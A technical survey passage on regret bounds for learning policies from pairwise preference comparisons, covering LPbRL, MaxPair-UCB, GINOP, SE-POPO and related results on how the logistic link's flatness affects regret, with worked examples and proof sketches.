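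A standard algorithm also fails if it treats each pair of policies as a single option and counts a win for the first policy as the reward, as *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) proves. The first policy's lead is largest when it is the best policy and its opponent is the worst, so an algorithm that does well on this objective settles on playing A against C. This adds half of 0.5, or 0.25, to its regret in every episode. Its regret in the original problem grows linearly with T unless all policies are equally good.

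### Keep the contenders and play the most uncertain pair

A good pair is two policies that could each be the best and whose difference in quality is still uncertain. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, applied this idea to a problem without dynamics, in which the learner sees a fresh list of K items each round and compares two of them. Their algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), drops every item that some other item clearly beats, then compares the two remaining items whose score difference is most uncertain.

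Pacchiano and colleagues apply the same rule to policies in Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL). The simpler version of the algorithm assumes the environment's transition probabilities are known, so the learner can compute the expected features φ(π) of any policy π without running it. The policy's expected score is s(π) = ⟨φ(π), w*⟩. (When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates the features and widens its margins to allow for the error.) In each episode t, the learner does the following.

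1. It computes the projected estimate w_t^L from all the labels so far.
2. It forms the set Π_t of every policy π such that, for every rival π′, ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), w_t^L⟩ + γ_t ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V̄_t⁻¹} ≥ 0.
3. It picks the two policies in Π_t with the largest value of ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}.
4. It runs both, records the trajectories and the label, and adds u_t u_tᵀ to V̄_t, where u_t = φ(π_t¹) − φ(π_t²).

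The matrix V̄_t starts at κλI and plays the same role as V_t in the confidence set, but it uses expected feature differences instead of observed ones. Under the condition in the second step, a policy's score can be lower than another policy's by no more than the uncertainty in their score difference. The norm in the third step is that uncertainty without the factor γ_t, which is the same for every pair. This norm will be called the width of the pair.

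In the example, with V̄ = V, the three pairs look like this:

| Pair | Estimated score difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | √(1/100 + 1/4) = 0.51 |
| A over C | 0.5 | √(1/100) = 0.10 |
| B over C | 0.4 | √(1/4) = 0.50 |

The learner eliminates C because C trails A by 0.5 and the uncertainty in that gap is only 0.1. Comparing C with B alone would not have eliminated C, because B leads C by 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.5. B trails A by 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.51, so the learner keeps B and compares it with A next.

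Each comparison of A with B narrows the width for that pair. After n comparisons, the squared width is 0.26/(1 + 0.26n). If the estimates don't move and γ stays at 1, the width falls below 0.1 after 97 comparisons. The learner then eliminates B and plays A against itself. This is as uninformative as when ordinary optimism played B against itself, but now there is nothing left to learn and the regret is zero. If A really is better by 0.1, each of the 97 comparisons adds 0.05 to the regret, for a total of 4.85. If B is better, the same comparisons will usually move the estimate in B's favour.

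The elimination step keeps the learner from comparing policies that are uncertain but clearly worse than another policy. Suppose there is a fourth policy, D = (0, −1), with an estimated score of −0.4. Its width against B is 1, the largest of any pair, so a learner that chose pairs only for information would compare B with D. LPbRL instead drops D, because D trails A by 0.9 with an uncertainty of only 0.51. Learning D's score more precisely would help the learner choose between A and B only by refining the second coordinate of ŵ, which comparisons of A with B also do.

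### Why the regret grows like √T

For now, the proof assumes that in every episode the true parameter w* lies within γ_t of the estimate w_t^L in the algorithm's norm, ‖w* − w_t^L‖_{V̄_t} ≤ γ_t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error in the estimated score difference between any two policies by γ_t times the pair's width.

1. **The best policy always stays in Π_t.** For any rival π, the true difference ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π), w*⟩ is at least zero. The estimated difference can be lower than the true one by at most γ_t‖φ(π*) − φ(π)‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}. Adding this amount to the estimate therefore gives a number that is at least zero, which is the condition for staying in the set.

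2. **The width of the played pair limits the regret.** Take either of the two policies that the learner plays, π_tⁱ. Because it is in Π_t, its estimated score is below that of π* by at most γ_t times the width of the pair (π*, π_tⁱ). The estimate may be wrong by the same amount again, so its true shortfall is at most 2γ_t times that width. Both π* and π_tⁱ are in Π_t, and the learner chose the widest pair there, so this width is no larger than that of the pair it played. Averaging over the two policies, the regret r_t in episode t satisfies r_t ≤ 2γ_t‖u_t‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}.

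3. **The widths cannot stay large.** Adding u_tu_tᵀ to V̄_t multiplies its determinant by 1 + ‖u_t‖²_{V̄_t⁻¹}. In the example, one comparison of A with B multiplies the determinant by 1.26. After T episodes the determinant is at most (κλ + 4B²T/d)^d, so there is a limit to how often wide comparisons can occur. If κλ ≥ 4B², no width exceeds 1, and for z between 0 and 1 we have z ≤ 2 log(1 + z). Summing over episodes gives Σ‖u_t‖²_{V̄_t⁻¹} ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

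4. **The sum of the widths follows.** By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence Σ‖u_t‖_{V̄_t⁻¹} ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/d)), and since γ_t never decreases,

R_score ≤ 2γ_T √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

The choice of pair matters in the second step. The learner doesn't know which policy is π*, so it cannot measure the width between π* and the policies it plays. Instead, it compares the two policies in Π_t with the largest width between them, since the unknown width can be no larger. Either the comparison is informative, or every remaining policy is nearly as good as the best.

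### Expected features and observed trajectories

The assumption at the start of the proof needs justification, because the confidence set from logistic regression uses V_t rather than V̄_t. V_t is the sum of x_ℓx_ℓᵀ, where x_ℓ is the feature difference between the two observed trajectories. V̄_t is the sum of u_ℓu_ℓᵀ and uses expected features, which the regret depends on.

On average, the trajectories are at least as informative as the expected features. Before the runs, the expected value of x_ℓ is u_ℓ, and the expected value of x_ℓx_ℓᵀ is u_ℓu_ℓᵀ plus the covariance matrix of x_ℓ, which can only add to it. But a particular set of runs can be less informative. Suppose two policies produce identical features half the time and differ by 2 in a single feature otherwise. The expected difference is 1, so after ten episodes V̄_t has grown by 10 in that direction. V_t has grown by 20 on average,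 but with probability 1/1,024 it has not grown at all, and V̄_t then overstates the information the learner has received.

Pacchiano and colleagues show that such bad luck has a limited total effect. In any fixed direction, each term of V_t is a number between 0 and 4B², so its variance is at most 4B² times its mean, and a concentration inequality for martingales keeps the running total from falling far below its expectation. They extend this from one direction to all directions by checking a fine grid of them. With high probability, in every episode,

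V̄_t ≤ 2V_t + 84B²d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ) I.

The two parameters w* and w_t^L both have norm at most W, so they are at most 2W apart. Together with the radius 2κβ_t of the original ellipsoid, this gives

γ_t = 2√2 κβ_t(δ) + α, where α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

The published algorithm uses 2κβ_t, which is too small for the proof, instead of 2√2 κβ_t. The published theorem also assumes only κλ ≥ B, but the third step needs κλ ≥ 4B². Correcting both changes the constants in the bound but not its order. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, the learner can use γ_t = 2κβ_t because trajectories equal their expectations.

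### What the bound amounts to

The quantity β_t contains a hidden dependence on κ through λ. Setting κλ = 4B² gives

κβ_T = 2BW√κ + κ√(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + T/d)).

The first term comes from the regularisation and is of order √κ. The second comes from the noise in the labels and is of order κ√d, up to logarithms. Since √κ = e^(BW) + e^(−BW), it is always larger than BW, so the second term dominates both the first term and α in order. Multiplying by √(dT log T) from the sum of the widths, LPbRL with known dynamics has score regret of order

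κd√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Pacchiano and colleagues describe their result differently in two places. A remark after the theorem gives the order as (W√(κB) + WB)d√T, which has √κ in place of κ and includes the regularisation term but not the noise term. The abstract omits κ. Their theorem for unknown dynamics has κd√T as its leading term, which agrees with the calculation here. The difference matters because in the earlier example κ is 150, while √κ is only about 12.

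The factor d√T is close to the best possible. Lower bounds of that order hold for linear bandits, where the learner sees numerical rewards, and Pacchiano and colleagues cite a reduction that extends them to preferences. Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm removes items in stages and has regret of order √(dT log K). That is better than d√T when there are few items, but when the items are policies, log K can be much larger than d. For the history-dependent policies in the five-step environment described earlier, log K is about 473.

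The constants in the regret bound are large. With two features, B = W = 1 and δ = 0.05, κ is 9.5 and no policy can fall short of the best by more than 2. The bound takes just over ten million episodes to improve on the trivial limit of 2 per episode. In a deterministic environment, where the trajectory correction is unnecessary, it takes about 1.3 million. The bound shows how regret grows, but the actual regret can be far smaller. In the three-policy example, the second step of the proof bounds the regret of one comparison of A with B by 1.02, but the actual regret is 0.05 if the estimates are right.

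The same bound limits the sample complexity. If the learner stops after T episodes and randomly draws one of the 2T policies it played, that policy's expected shortfall is the regret divided by T. This falls below ε once T is of order κ²d²/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

### Letting the estimated scores count

LPbRL does not use the estimated scores once it has formed Π_t, which can be wasteful. In the earlier example with policies A, B, C and D, raising γ to 1.8 narrowly keeps D in the set, since D trails A by 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.918. The learner then compares B and D because they form the widest pair, even though their estimated scores are 0.1 and 0.9 below A's.

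Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use a rule that weighs both considerations. It is the last stage of an algorithm that first discards options in rounds of increasing precision. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) presents it as a method in its own right, MaxPair-UCB, which needs no separate set of contenders. In terms of policies, the learner picks the pair that maximises

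⟨φ(π¹) + φ(π²), w_t^L⟩ + γ_t‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}.

The first term is larger when both policies have high estimated scores, and the second is larger when they differ in uncertain directions. With γ = 1.8, the pair A and B gets 0.9 + 0.918 = 1.818, while B and D gets 0 + 1.8, so this rule compares A with B. That pair's estimated average shortfall is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for LPbRL's choice. With γ = 1, the two rules choose the same pair, and both stop comparing A with B when that pair's width falls below 0.1.

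The regret argument is also shorter, because it needs no elimination step. The chosen pair does at least as well on this objective as the pair (π*, π_t¹), which rearranges to

⟨φ(π*) − φ(π_t²), w_t^L⟩ + γ_t‖φ(π*) − φ(π_t¹)‖_{V̄_t⁻¹} ≤ γ_t‖u_t‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}.

The same inequality holds with π_t¹ and π_t² exchanged. The left-hand sides of the two inequalities add up to the estimated shortfalls of both policies plus the largest possible errors in those estimates. This sum is at least 2r_t, so r_t ≤ γ_t‖u_t‖_{V̄_t⁻¹}, which is half the bound for LPbRL. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

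### Comparing everything with one fixed policy

Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty of choosing a pair by always comparing against a fixed reference policy π₀, which could be an approved controller or a pretrained model. Their learner optimistically estimates each policy's chance of beating π₀ and runs the policy with the highest estimate. They contrast this with methods that must keep a set of near-optimal policies and select an exploratory pair from it.

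Ordinary optimism works here because the learner chooses policies by how large their lead over the reference policy could be, and the label measures that lead. In the three-policy example with C as the reference, A's lead could be as large as 0.6 and B's as large as 0.9, so the learner compares B with C. The feature difference is (0, 1), and the comparison reduces the uncertainty about B's lead. If the estimates don't change, B's optimistic lead drops below 0.6 after 22 comparisons and the learner switches to A.

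Running the reference policy π₀ in every episode adds regret that Shi and colleagues' definition leaves out, because that definition counts only the learner's own policy. If regret is instead averaged over both policies, a π₀ that scores 0.2 less than the best policy adds 0.1 per episode, or 100 over 1,000 episodes. This contribution grows linearly in T even if the learner plays the best policy from the start.

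Whether the performance of the reference policy π₀ matters during learning depends on how the comparisons are collected. If a laboratory runs π₀ in simulation and only wants a good final policy, poor performance by π₀ harms nobody. If actual users receive two versions of a service and choose between them, half of what they receive comes from π₀. Kausik and colleagues defend the two-policy measure by arguing that people who use a deployed system should be satisfied with both options they are offered.

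A weak reference policy also makes the labels less useful. Suppose two candidates score 5 and 5.2 more than π₀, so they beat it 99.3% and 99.5% of the time. By a standard variance calculation, measuring the 0.2 difference between the candidates by comparing each with π₀ takes about 165 times as many labels as comparing them directly. Even a reference policy about as good as the candidates would require four times as many.

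### A reduction for other confidence sets

The argument for LPbRL uses linear scores in only a few places. Kausik and colleagues generalize it to convert algorithms that learn from feedback on individual trajectories into algorithms that learn from comparisons. Their setting also allows the judge to have hidden internal states, such as a reader's changing mood, and to give feedback at several points in an episode.

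The reduction starts from an optimistic algorithm that keeps a confidence set of models, each consisting of transition probabilities P and a function f that scores trajectories. It builds the same kind of set from comparisons by treating each label as evidence about the score difference f(τ¹) − f(τ²). It then keeps the policies that are best under at least one model in the set. From these, it runs the pair whose difference in expected score varies most between two models in the set.

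Write V(P, f, π) for the expected score of π under the model (P, f), and let (P*, f*) be the true model. The guarantee requires three conditions:

1. The true transition probabilities and score function belong to known classes, and scores are bounded. The link function and its inverse are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded.
2. With high probability, the confidence set contains the true model in every episode.
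3. The models in the set predict well, in total, on the policies that the learner actually plays. For any models (P_t, f_t) drawn from the successive confidence sets, the sum of V(P_t, f_t, π_t) − V(P*, f_t, π_t) over T episodes is at most C_P in absolute value, and the sum of V(P*, f_t, π_t) − V(P*, f*, π_t) is at most C_F, up to logarithmic factors.

The score regret is then of order C_P + C_F, where C_F refers to the class of score differences. C_P is zero when the dynamics are known. The inverse of the logistic link has maximum slope κ over the allowed range, so the curvature enters through the first condition.

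The proof follows the same steps as before. Each played policy is the best one under some model in the set, so π* is no better under that model. If π* is better under the true model, the two models disagree by at least its true lead. Since π* is also a candidate, this disagreement is no larger than the greatest disagreement about the pair that the learner plays, and the third condition bounds the total of these greatest disagreements.

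The reduction's candidate set is somewhat stricter than LPbRL's. Suppose policy P's score could be anything from −1 to 1, policy Q's score is always the negative of P's, and policy M is known to score −0.1. M might beat either P or Q, but it cannot beat both, because one of them always scores at least 0. LPbRL keeps M because it checks each rival separately, while the reduction drops M because no single model makes it the best policy.

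The third condition makes this a reduction for a particular kind of algorithm. A low-regret algorithm whose confidence sets are unavailable cannot be plugged in, and the failure of the simpler reduction to pairs shows why low regret alone would not suffice. (Kausik and colleagues also give a version for algorithms that add exploration bonuses to their estimates instead of keeping a set of models.)

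Their final bound replaces the complexity of the class of score differences with that of the original class of score functions. They measure complexity by the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a new input can surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones, and state that taking differences increases it at most ninefold. The proof uses the inequality a² + b² ≤ 2(a + b)², which can fail when a and b have opposite signs. For example, a = 1 and b = −1 give 2 ≤ 0. The reduction doesn't depend on this step, but in general its bound has to be stated in terms of score differences. Linear scores avoid the problem because a difference of two linear scores is a linear function of the feature difference with the same d parameters.

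## What does the flatness of the logistic curve cost, and can it be avoided?

LPbRL's regret bound is of order κd√T, and κ can easily be its largest factor. Since κ = e^R + e^(−R) + 2, where R is the largest allowed score difference, κ is about 10 for R = 2, about 150 for R = 5 and 22,028 for R = 10. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), which studies comparisons between single options, mentions this last value as an example. If regret is proportional to κ, the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret is proportional to κ², which is about 485 million for R = 10.

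### What a label on a lopsided pair reveals

Suppose there is one feature, the true parameter is w = 1, and the learner makes 100 comparisons with the same feature difference x. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, is x²σ′(xw) per label, so the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(100x²σ′(x)).

| Feature difference x | First trajectory wins | 1/σ′(x) | Standard error of ŵ | Chance that all 100 labels agree |
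|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 0.15 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 1.5 | 99.5% |

Going from x = 1 to x = 2 helps because an error in w has twice the effect on the score difference, while the slope of the curve falls only by about half. The best x is about 2.4, where the first trajectory wins 92% of the time. Beyond that, the slope falls by nearly a factor of e for each unit increase in x, and x² grows too slowly to offset this.

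The standard error of 1.5 for x = 10 understates the uncertainty in w. It is a large-sample approximation, and in 99.5% of such experiments the first trajectory wins every comparison, so the labels set no upper limit on w.

This loss of information matters for estimating w, but finding a good policy may not require knowing w. If one policy beats another in all of 100 comparisons, the learner can discard the losing policy without determining whether the score gap is 5 or 10. Whether κ must appear in the regret therefore depends on whether a good algorithm ever has to measure score differences on the flat part of the curve.

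### From κ to √κ

The factor κ in LPbRL's bound comes from the radius of its confidence ellipsoid. The likelihood-ratio argument of Lee and colleagues reduces that radius to order √κ, and using the smaller ellipsoid in the proof for known dynamics gives regret of order √κ·d√T. For general environments, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove regret of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. They assume a planning routine that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward function. The additional √d arises because their algorithm picks policies by drawing random reward parameters instead of by optimism.

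Taking the square root of κ halves the exponent, but √κ is about e^(R/2), so it still grows exponentially with R. It is about 148 for R = 10 and about 22,026 for R = 20, which is roughly the value of κ itself at R = 10.

The Hessian-weighted sets have a radius with no factor of κ at all, so they might seem to settle the matter. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues remark that √κ reappears in the regret bound even with such a set. The reason lies in how fast the set shrinks. A comparison with score difference z adds only σ′(z)xxᵀ to the Hessian H_t. The determinant argument then limits the weighted sum

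Σ σ′(z_t)‖x_t‖²_{H_t⁻¹} to order d log T.

The regret bound depends on the same sum without the weights σ′(z_t). If every comparison could lie on the flattest part of the curve, each weight could be as small as 1/κ, and the unweighted sum could be κ times as large as the weighted one. After applying Cauchy–Schwarz, this becomes a factor of √κ in the regret bound. To remove it, a proof must show that the learner makes few comparisons on the flat part of the curve, or that errors there add little regret.

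### When errors on the flat part are cheap

In the logistic bandit, the learner's regret in a round is the shortfall in success probability, σ(z*) − σ(z_t), where z_t is the score of the option it plays and z* is the best option's score. On a flat stretch of the curve, the learner cannot estimate scores well, but large errors in the score hardly change the probability, so they add little regret.

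The two effects partly cancel. An error of size e in the score costs about σ′(z_t)e in probability. With a Hessian-weighted set, e is at most of order √d·‖x_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}, so the regret in one round is of order

√d · √σ′(z_t) · [ √σ′(z_t)‖x_t‖_{H_t⁻¹} ].

The squared terms in brackets sum to order d log T. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the total regret is of order d√(Σσ′(z_t)), up to logarithmic factors, plus a correction for the curvature of σ between z_t and z*.

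Since σ′ is never more than 1/4, the leading term is at most of order d√T. Faury and colleagues proved the first bound of this form, d√T + κd². The simpler of their two algorithms still has regret of order d√(κT). The other removes κ from the leading term and leaves it in a term that grows only logarithmically with T.

Abeille and colleagues observed that replacing every slope by 1/4 makes the regret bound looser than necessary. A learner that is doing well plays options close to the best one most of the time, so most of the slopes σ′(z_t) are close to the slope at the best option. They write that slope as 1/κ* and obtain a leading term of order d√(T/κ*), so a flatter curve at the optimum reduces the regret. For example, if even the best advertisement gets one click per thousand views, κ* is about 1,000 and the leading term is about 32 times smaller than d√T. In that situation, choosing a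 bad advertisement loses at most one click per thousand views.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate when the options are all the vectors of length 1. A learner with low regret plays close to the best option, so it rarely tests directions at right angles to it. Suppose another parameter differs from the true one by r in such a direction. Ignoring the dimension, the learner can't reliably tell the two parameters apart from the labels while r² is at most of order √(κ*/T). If the other parameter were the true one, the same choices would add regret of about r²/κ* per round, or √(T/κ*) over T rounds. The result is local, meaning that for every problem with T at least d²κ*, no algorithm does better than order d√(T/κ*) on both that problem and its hardest close neighbour.

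The remaining dependence on κ comes from an early phase in which the learner still tries what Abeille and colleagues call detrimental arms. These are much worse than the best option and almost always return 0, so trying them adds a lot of regret and gives little information. When the best option succeeds more than half the time, the detrimental arms are those with a score of −1 or less. The early phase adds regret of order κd² at worst. It adds only order d² + dK if there are at most K detrimental arms, and order d³ if the options fill the unit ball, with no exponential factor in either case.

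*Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) extends these results from binary outcomes to K outcomes with known rewards, and proves upper and lower bounds proportional to d√(KT/κ*). In this version, 1/κ* is proportional to the variance of the reward at the best option, which for a binary outcome is the slope σ′(z*).

### A good pair sits in the middle of the curve

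These results must be converted before they apply to regret measured in scores. Near the optimum, a loss of 1/κ* in success probability corresponds to a loss of about 1 in score, so the conversion multiplies d√(T/κ*) by κ* and gives d√(κ*T). A flatter curve at the optimum, which lowered the earlier bound, therefore raises this one. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) makes this conversion and states that an adapted version of the earlier lower bound confirms the dependence on κ*.

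Pairwise comparisons can avoid the flat parts of the logistic curve because each label depends on the difference between two options' scores. When the best option is compared with itself, this difference is 0 and the slope is 1/4, so κ* is always 4, however large the scores are. As the learner improves, both options in its pair approach the best score, so their difference approaches 0, where the curve is steepest.

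Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this into a regret bound for one-step duels. Their algorithm, GINOP, uses nearly the same rule as MaxPair-UCB, but its uncertainty term ω_t is the most that any two models in a likelihood-based confidence set differ on the pair's score difference. The regret r_t of a round is again at most ω_t.

The new step uses the fact that a lopsided pair must also be a bad pair. If r_t is the average shortfall of the two options, their score difference z_t is at most 2r_t in absolute value. The proof splits the uncertainty in two,

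ω_t = 2√σ′(z_t)·ω_t + (1 − 2√σ′(z_t))·ω_t.

The bracket in the second part is 0 for a tie and never exceeds √r_t. Summing over rounds and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the second part gives

R_score ≤ a + b√R_score, where a = 2Σ√σ′(z_t)·ω_t and b² = Σω_t².

This implies R_score ≤ 2a + b². (The published proof concludes a + 2b², which does not follow, but only the constants change.) The slope weights in a are the ones that the determinant argument controls, so a is of order d√T for linear scores. The term b² has no such weights and is of order κd³. The result is

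regret of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors.

The leading term matches a known lower bound for linear duels. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the phased algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* has an earlier bound that also has no κ in the leading term, for a judge whose scores lie in a known kernel class (a family of smooth functions).

The κd³ term is lower-order only when the number of duels T is very large. With ten features and scores between −5 and 5, κd³ is about 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d√T reaches that size only after about five trillion duels, and the older rate √κ·d√T gives a smaller bound until about 220 million duels. The newer bound gives the long-run rate, but it leaves open whether the exponential dependence on the score range is avoidable early on.

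The experiments use much shorter runs. With ten features, 30 options and 2,000 duels, averaged over 20 trials, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP and two other methods for linear scores. At that length κd³ exceeds d√T for any possible κ, so the runs cannot confirm the √T rate. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute GINOP's advantage to the other methods' exploration bonuses, which contain κ and cause too much exploration. The phased kernel algorithm has no κ factor, and its regret in the kernel experiment was comparable to GINOP's.

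### Random transitions break the argument

If the environment is deterministic and the learner knows its dynamics, each sequence of actions produces one trajectory, so the learner can treat whole sequences as options and apply GINOP's bound directly. With random transitions, two equally good policies, or even two runs of the best policy, can produce trajectories with very different scores, so the relation between z_t and r_t no longer holds.

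For multi-step problems with random transitions and a logistic link, there appears to be no published regret bound whose leading term is free of κ. The leading term is proportional to κ in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound and to √κ in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound. The latter also cite an earlier randomised algorithm for linear environments whose bound has the √κ factor. In Pavlovic and colleagues' 2026 bound for kernel models of the reward and the dynamics, κ multiplies every term. Their κ is 22,028 for ten-step episodes with per-step rewards between 0 and 1. *Human-in-the-loop*, the 2022 paper that defines wins by averaging over trajectories, avoids κ, but only by assuming a linear preference model, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out.

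A simple calculation suggests that the exponential factor is too pessimistic. Suppose all scores lie in a range of length 10, divided into ten intervals of length 1. Whatever the distribution of scores, two independent runs of the same policy land in the same interval with probability at least 1/10. Their scores then differ by at most 1, so the slope is at least 0.197. The average slope over pairs of runs is therefore at least 0.0197, and its inverse is at most about 51, compared with a κ of 22,028.

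This does not prove a regret bound, because the close pairs might not be informative about the features that matter. For example, two runs might have similar scores only when they pass through exactly the same states and actions, which makes their feature difference zero. A proof would have to show that enough close pairs differ in the features the learner is still uncertain about.

### Raising the standard of comparison in stages

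The choice of opponent matters even in one-step problems. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes a response to a prompt, and a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. The paper treats each whole response as a single action. R_max is the largest possible difference between the scores of two responses, so κ is about e^(R_max).

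Several earlier methods draw the second response from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. With such a weak reference, the labels give little information about which of two good candidates is better. If the reference response scores 0, responses scoring 9 and 10 beat it 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Against a response that scores 9, they would win 50% and 73% of the time.

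The algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages.

1. The first opponent is the reference model.
2. In each round of a stage, the learner draws a prompt, one response from its current policy and one from the opponent, and receives a label.
3. It refits a reward model by maximising the likelihood of the labels plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the predicted rate at which the policy derived from that reward model beats the opponent.
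4. At the end of the stage, a uniform mixture of the policies from that stage becomes the next opponent. After about R_max stages, the last mixture is the output.

The bonus in the third step makes the win-rate estimates optimistic, whereas earlier methods used optimistic estimates of scores. Each label directly records a win or a loss, so the learner can estimate win rates without dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. Within one stage, the total shortfall in win rate against the opponent is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and a term for staying close to the reference model.

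A lemma then converts win rates into scores. If a response y scores at most 1 more than the opponent's response, its shortfall in score relative to the best response is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. This holds because the best response scores at least as much as the opponent's, so the range between y's lead over the opponent and the best response's lead always reaches the steep part of the curve. A small shortfall in score therefore lowers the win rate by a proportional amount, and a large one lowers it by at least a constant amount. Since no shortfall in score exceeds R_max, a factor linear in R_max is enough. The lemma may not apply while the opponent is still weak, but it isn't needed then. A fixed response that beats the opponent 90% of the time scores ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the opponent, so ordinary accuracy in win rates is enough to raise the opponent's score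 by a constant amount in each stage until the lemma applies.

With ⌈R_max⌉ stages, the number of labels sufficient for a policy within ε of the best is of order

d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. This answered an open question about whether the exponential dependence was avoidable. The improvement takes effect late, however. A regret of order √κ·d√T corresponds to about e^(R_max)·d²/ε² labels, and R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21.5. At R_max = 10 the two factors are ten million and 22,026.

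The theorem also assumes that the win probability itself is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and the two responses. A logistic function of linear scores is generally not linear in the same features, so this d is not interchangeable with the d in the earlier bounds. An appendix replaces the theorem's d with a more general measure of complexity.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a reward model in place of human judges. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without an exploration bonus, and with XPO, which adds a score-based bonus. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO's final win rate was 73.3%, only slightly above XPO's 73.0% and DPO's 72.4%. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length, the win rates were 40.1%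 for SE-POPO, 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. The tested version of SE-POPO leaves out part of its bonus because generating fresh responses during training was too slow.

A separate, more informative test of the opponent's role compared two versions of iterative DPO. One drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew one from the current policy and one from the original model. After the second iteration, the two versions beat the original model almost equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09, respectively. At that stage, the win rate against a weak opponent barely changed even when the reward improved.

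### Two sampling rules that fail for exponentially long

Those results show that one algorithm avoids the exponential factor, but not that the factor actually affects the earlier ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves lower bounds for earlier optimistic sampling rules. Its setting has A possible actions, no prompts and rewards between 0 and r_max. The goal is to maximize expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the reference policy's. The weight β is unrelated to the radius β_t. For a given reward function r, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β).

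The first method they target is VPO, a 2024 method that draws both actions from the current policy. Since comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, VPO measures each action's reward relative to the average reward under a fixed *calibration policy*. Its bonus favours reward models in which the learner's policy scores far above that average.

Suppose action a₀ has reward 1, actions a₁ and a₂ have reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The calibration policy chooses a₀ more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include a₀. The label then gives no information about a₀, and the most optimistic reward model assigns 0 to a₀ and r_max to one of the other actions. The next policy chooses a₀ with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(r_max/β)), so the next pair will probably leave out a₀ too, and the same thing repeats. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays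 at least 1/2 below the optimum for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

This failure happens because the learner favours a₁ and a₂ for their uncertain lead over a₀, but then compares them with each other instead of with a₀. The exponential comes from the policy's weights e^(r/β), and the flatness of the logistic curve plays no part in the failure.

One obvious repair, drawing the second action from the fixed reference policy, can fail because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences. In the second example, actions a₀, a₁ and a₂ have rewards 0, r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy chooses a₀ with probability 1 − 2/M and each of the others with probability 1/M. Nearly every comparison is against a₀, and a₁ and a₂ both nearly always win, so the learner cannot tell which of them is better. With probability at least 1/64, the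 learner's policy stays at least 0.01 below the optimum for min(M, e^(r_max)/2) rounds. The constants 1/64 and 0.01 are small, but the number of rounds grows exponentially with r_max if M does too.

Li and Yan use the learner's current policy as the calibration policy. Their algorithm chooses the next policy using an optimistic estimate of its lead over the current one, then compares an action from each. This comparison measures exactly the lead to which the bonus was applied. The opponent improves over time and is replaced after every round, rather than after every stage as in SE-POPO.

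For β = 0, where only reward counts, the regret is of order

(A^(3/2)·r_max^(3/2) + A²·r_max)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

No term is exponential in r_max, including the lower-order terms. Each policy is the opponent in the next round, so counting both actions in a pair hardly changes the total.

The proof does not require accurate estimates of large gaps. Many comparisons between a good action and a much worse one may not show whether the gap is 5 or 10, but they do show that it is large. The learner's policy then rarely chooses the worse action, so the error in the estimated gap rarely affects the regret.

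With β > 0, the reference policy can keep a bad action in play, because departing from the reference is itself costly. Li and Yan assume that if people prefer one action to another by odds of at least τ, the reference policy's odds for the same pair are at least 1/M. The regret is then at most

(τ + M^β·T^((β+1)/(β+2))) times a polynomial in A, r_max and log T.

For β = 1, the exponent of T is 2/3. For β = 0.02, a value used in training the language model InstructGPT, it is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of √T. Earlier methods had regret of order √T, multiplied by a factor exponential in r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids the exponential factor must have regret that grows faster than √T.

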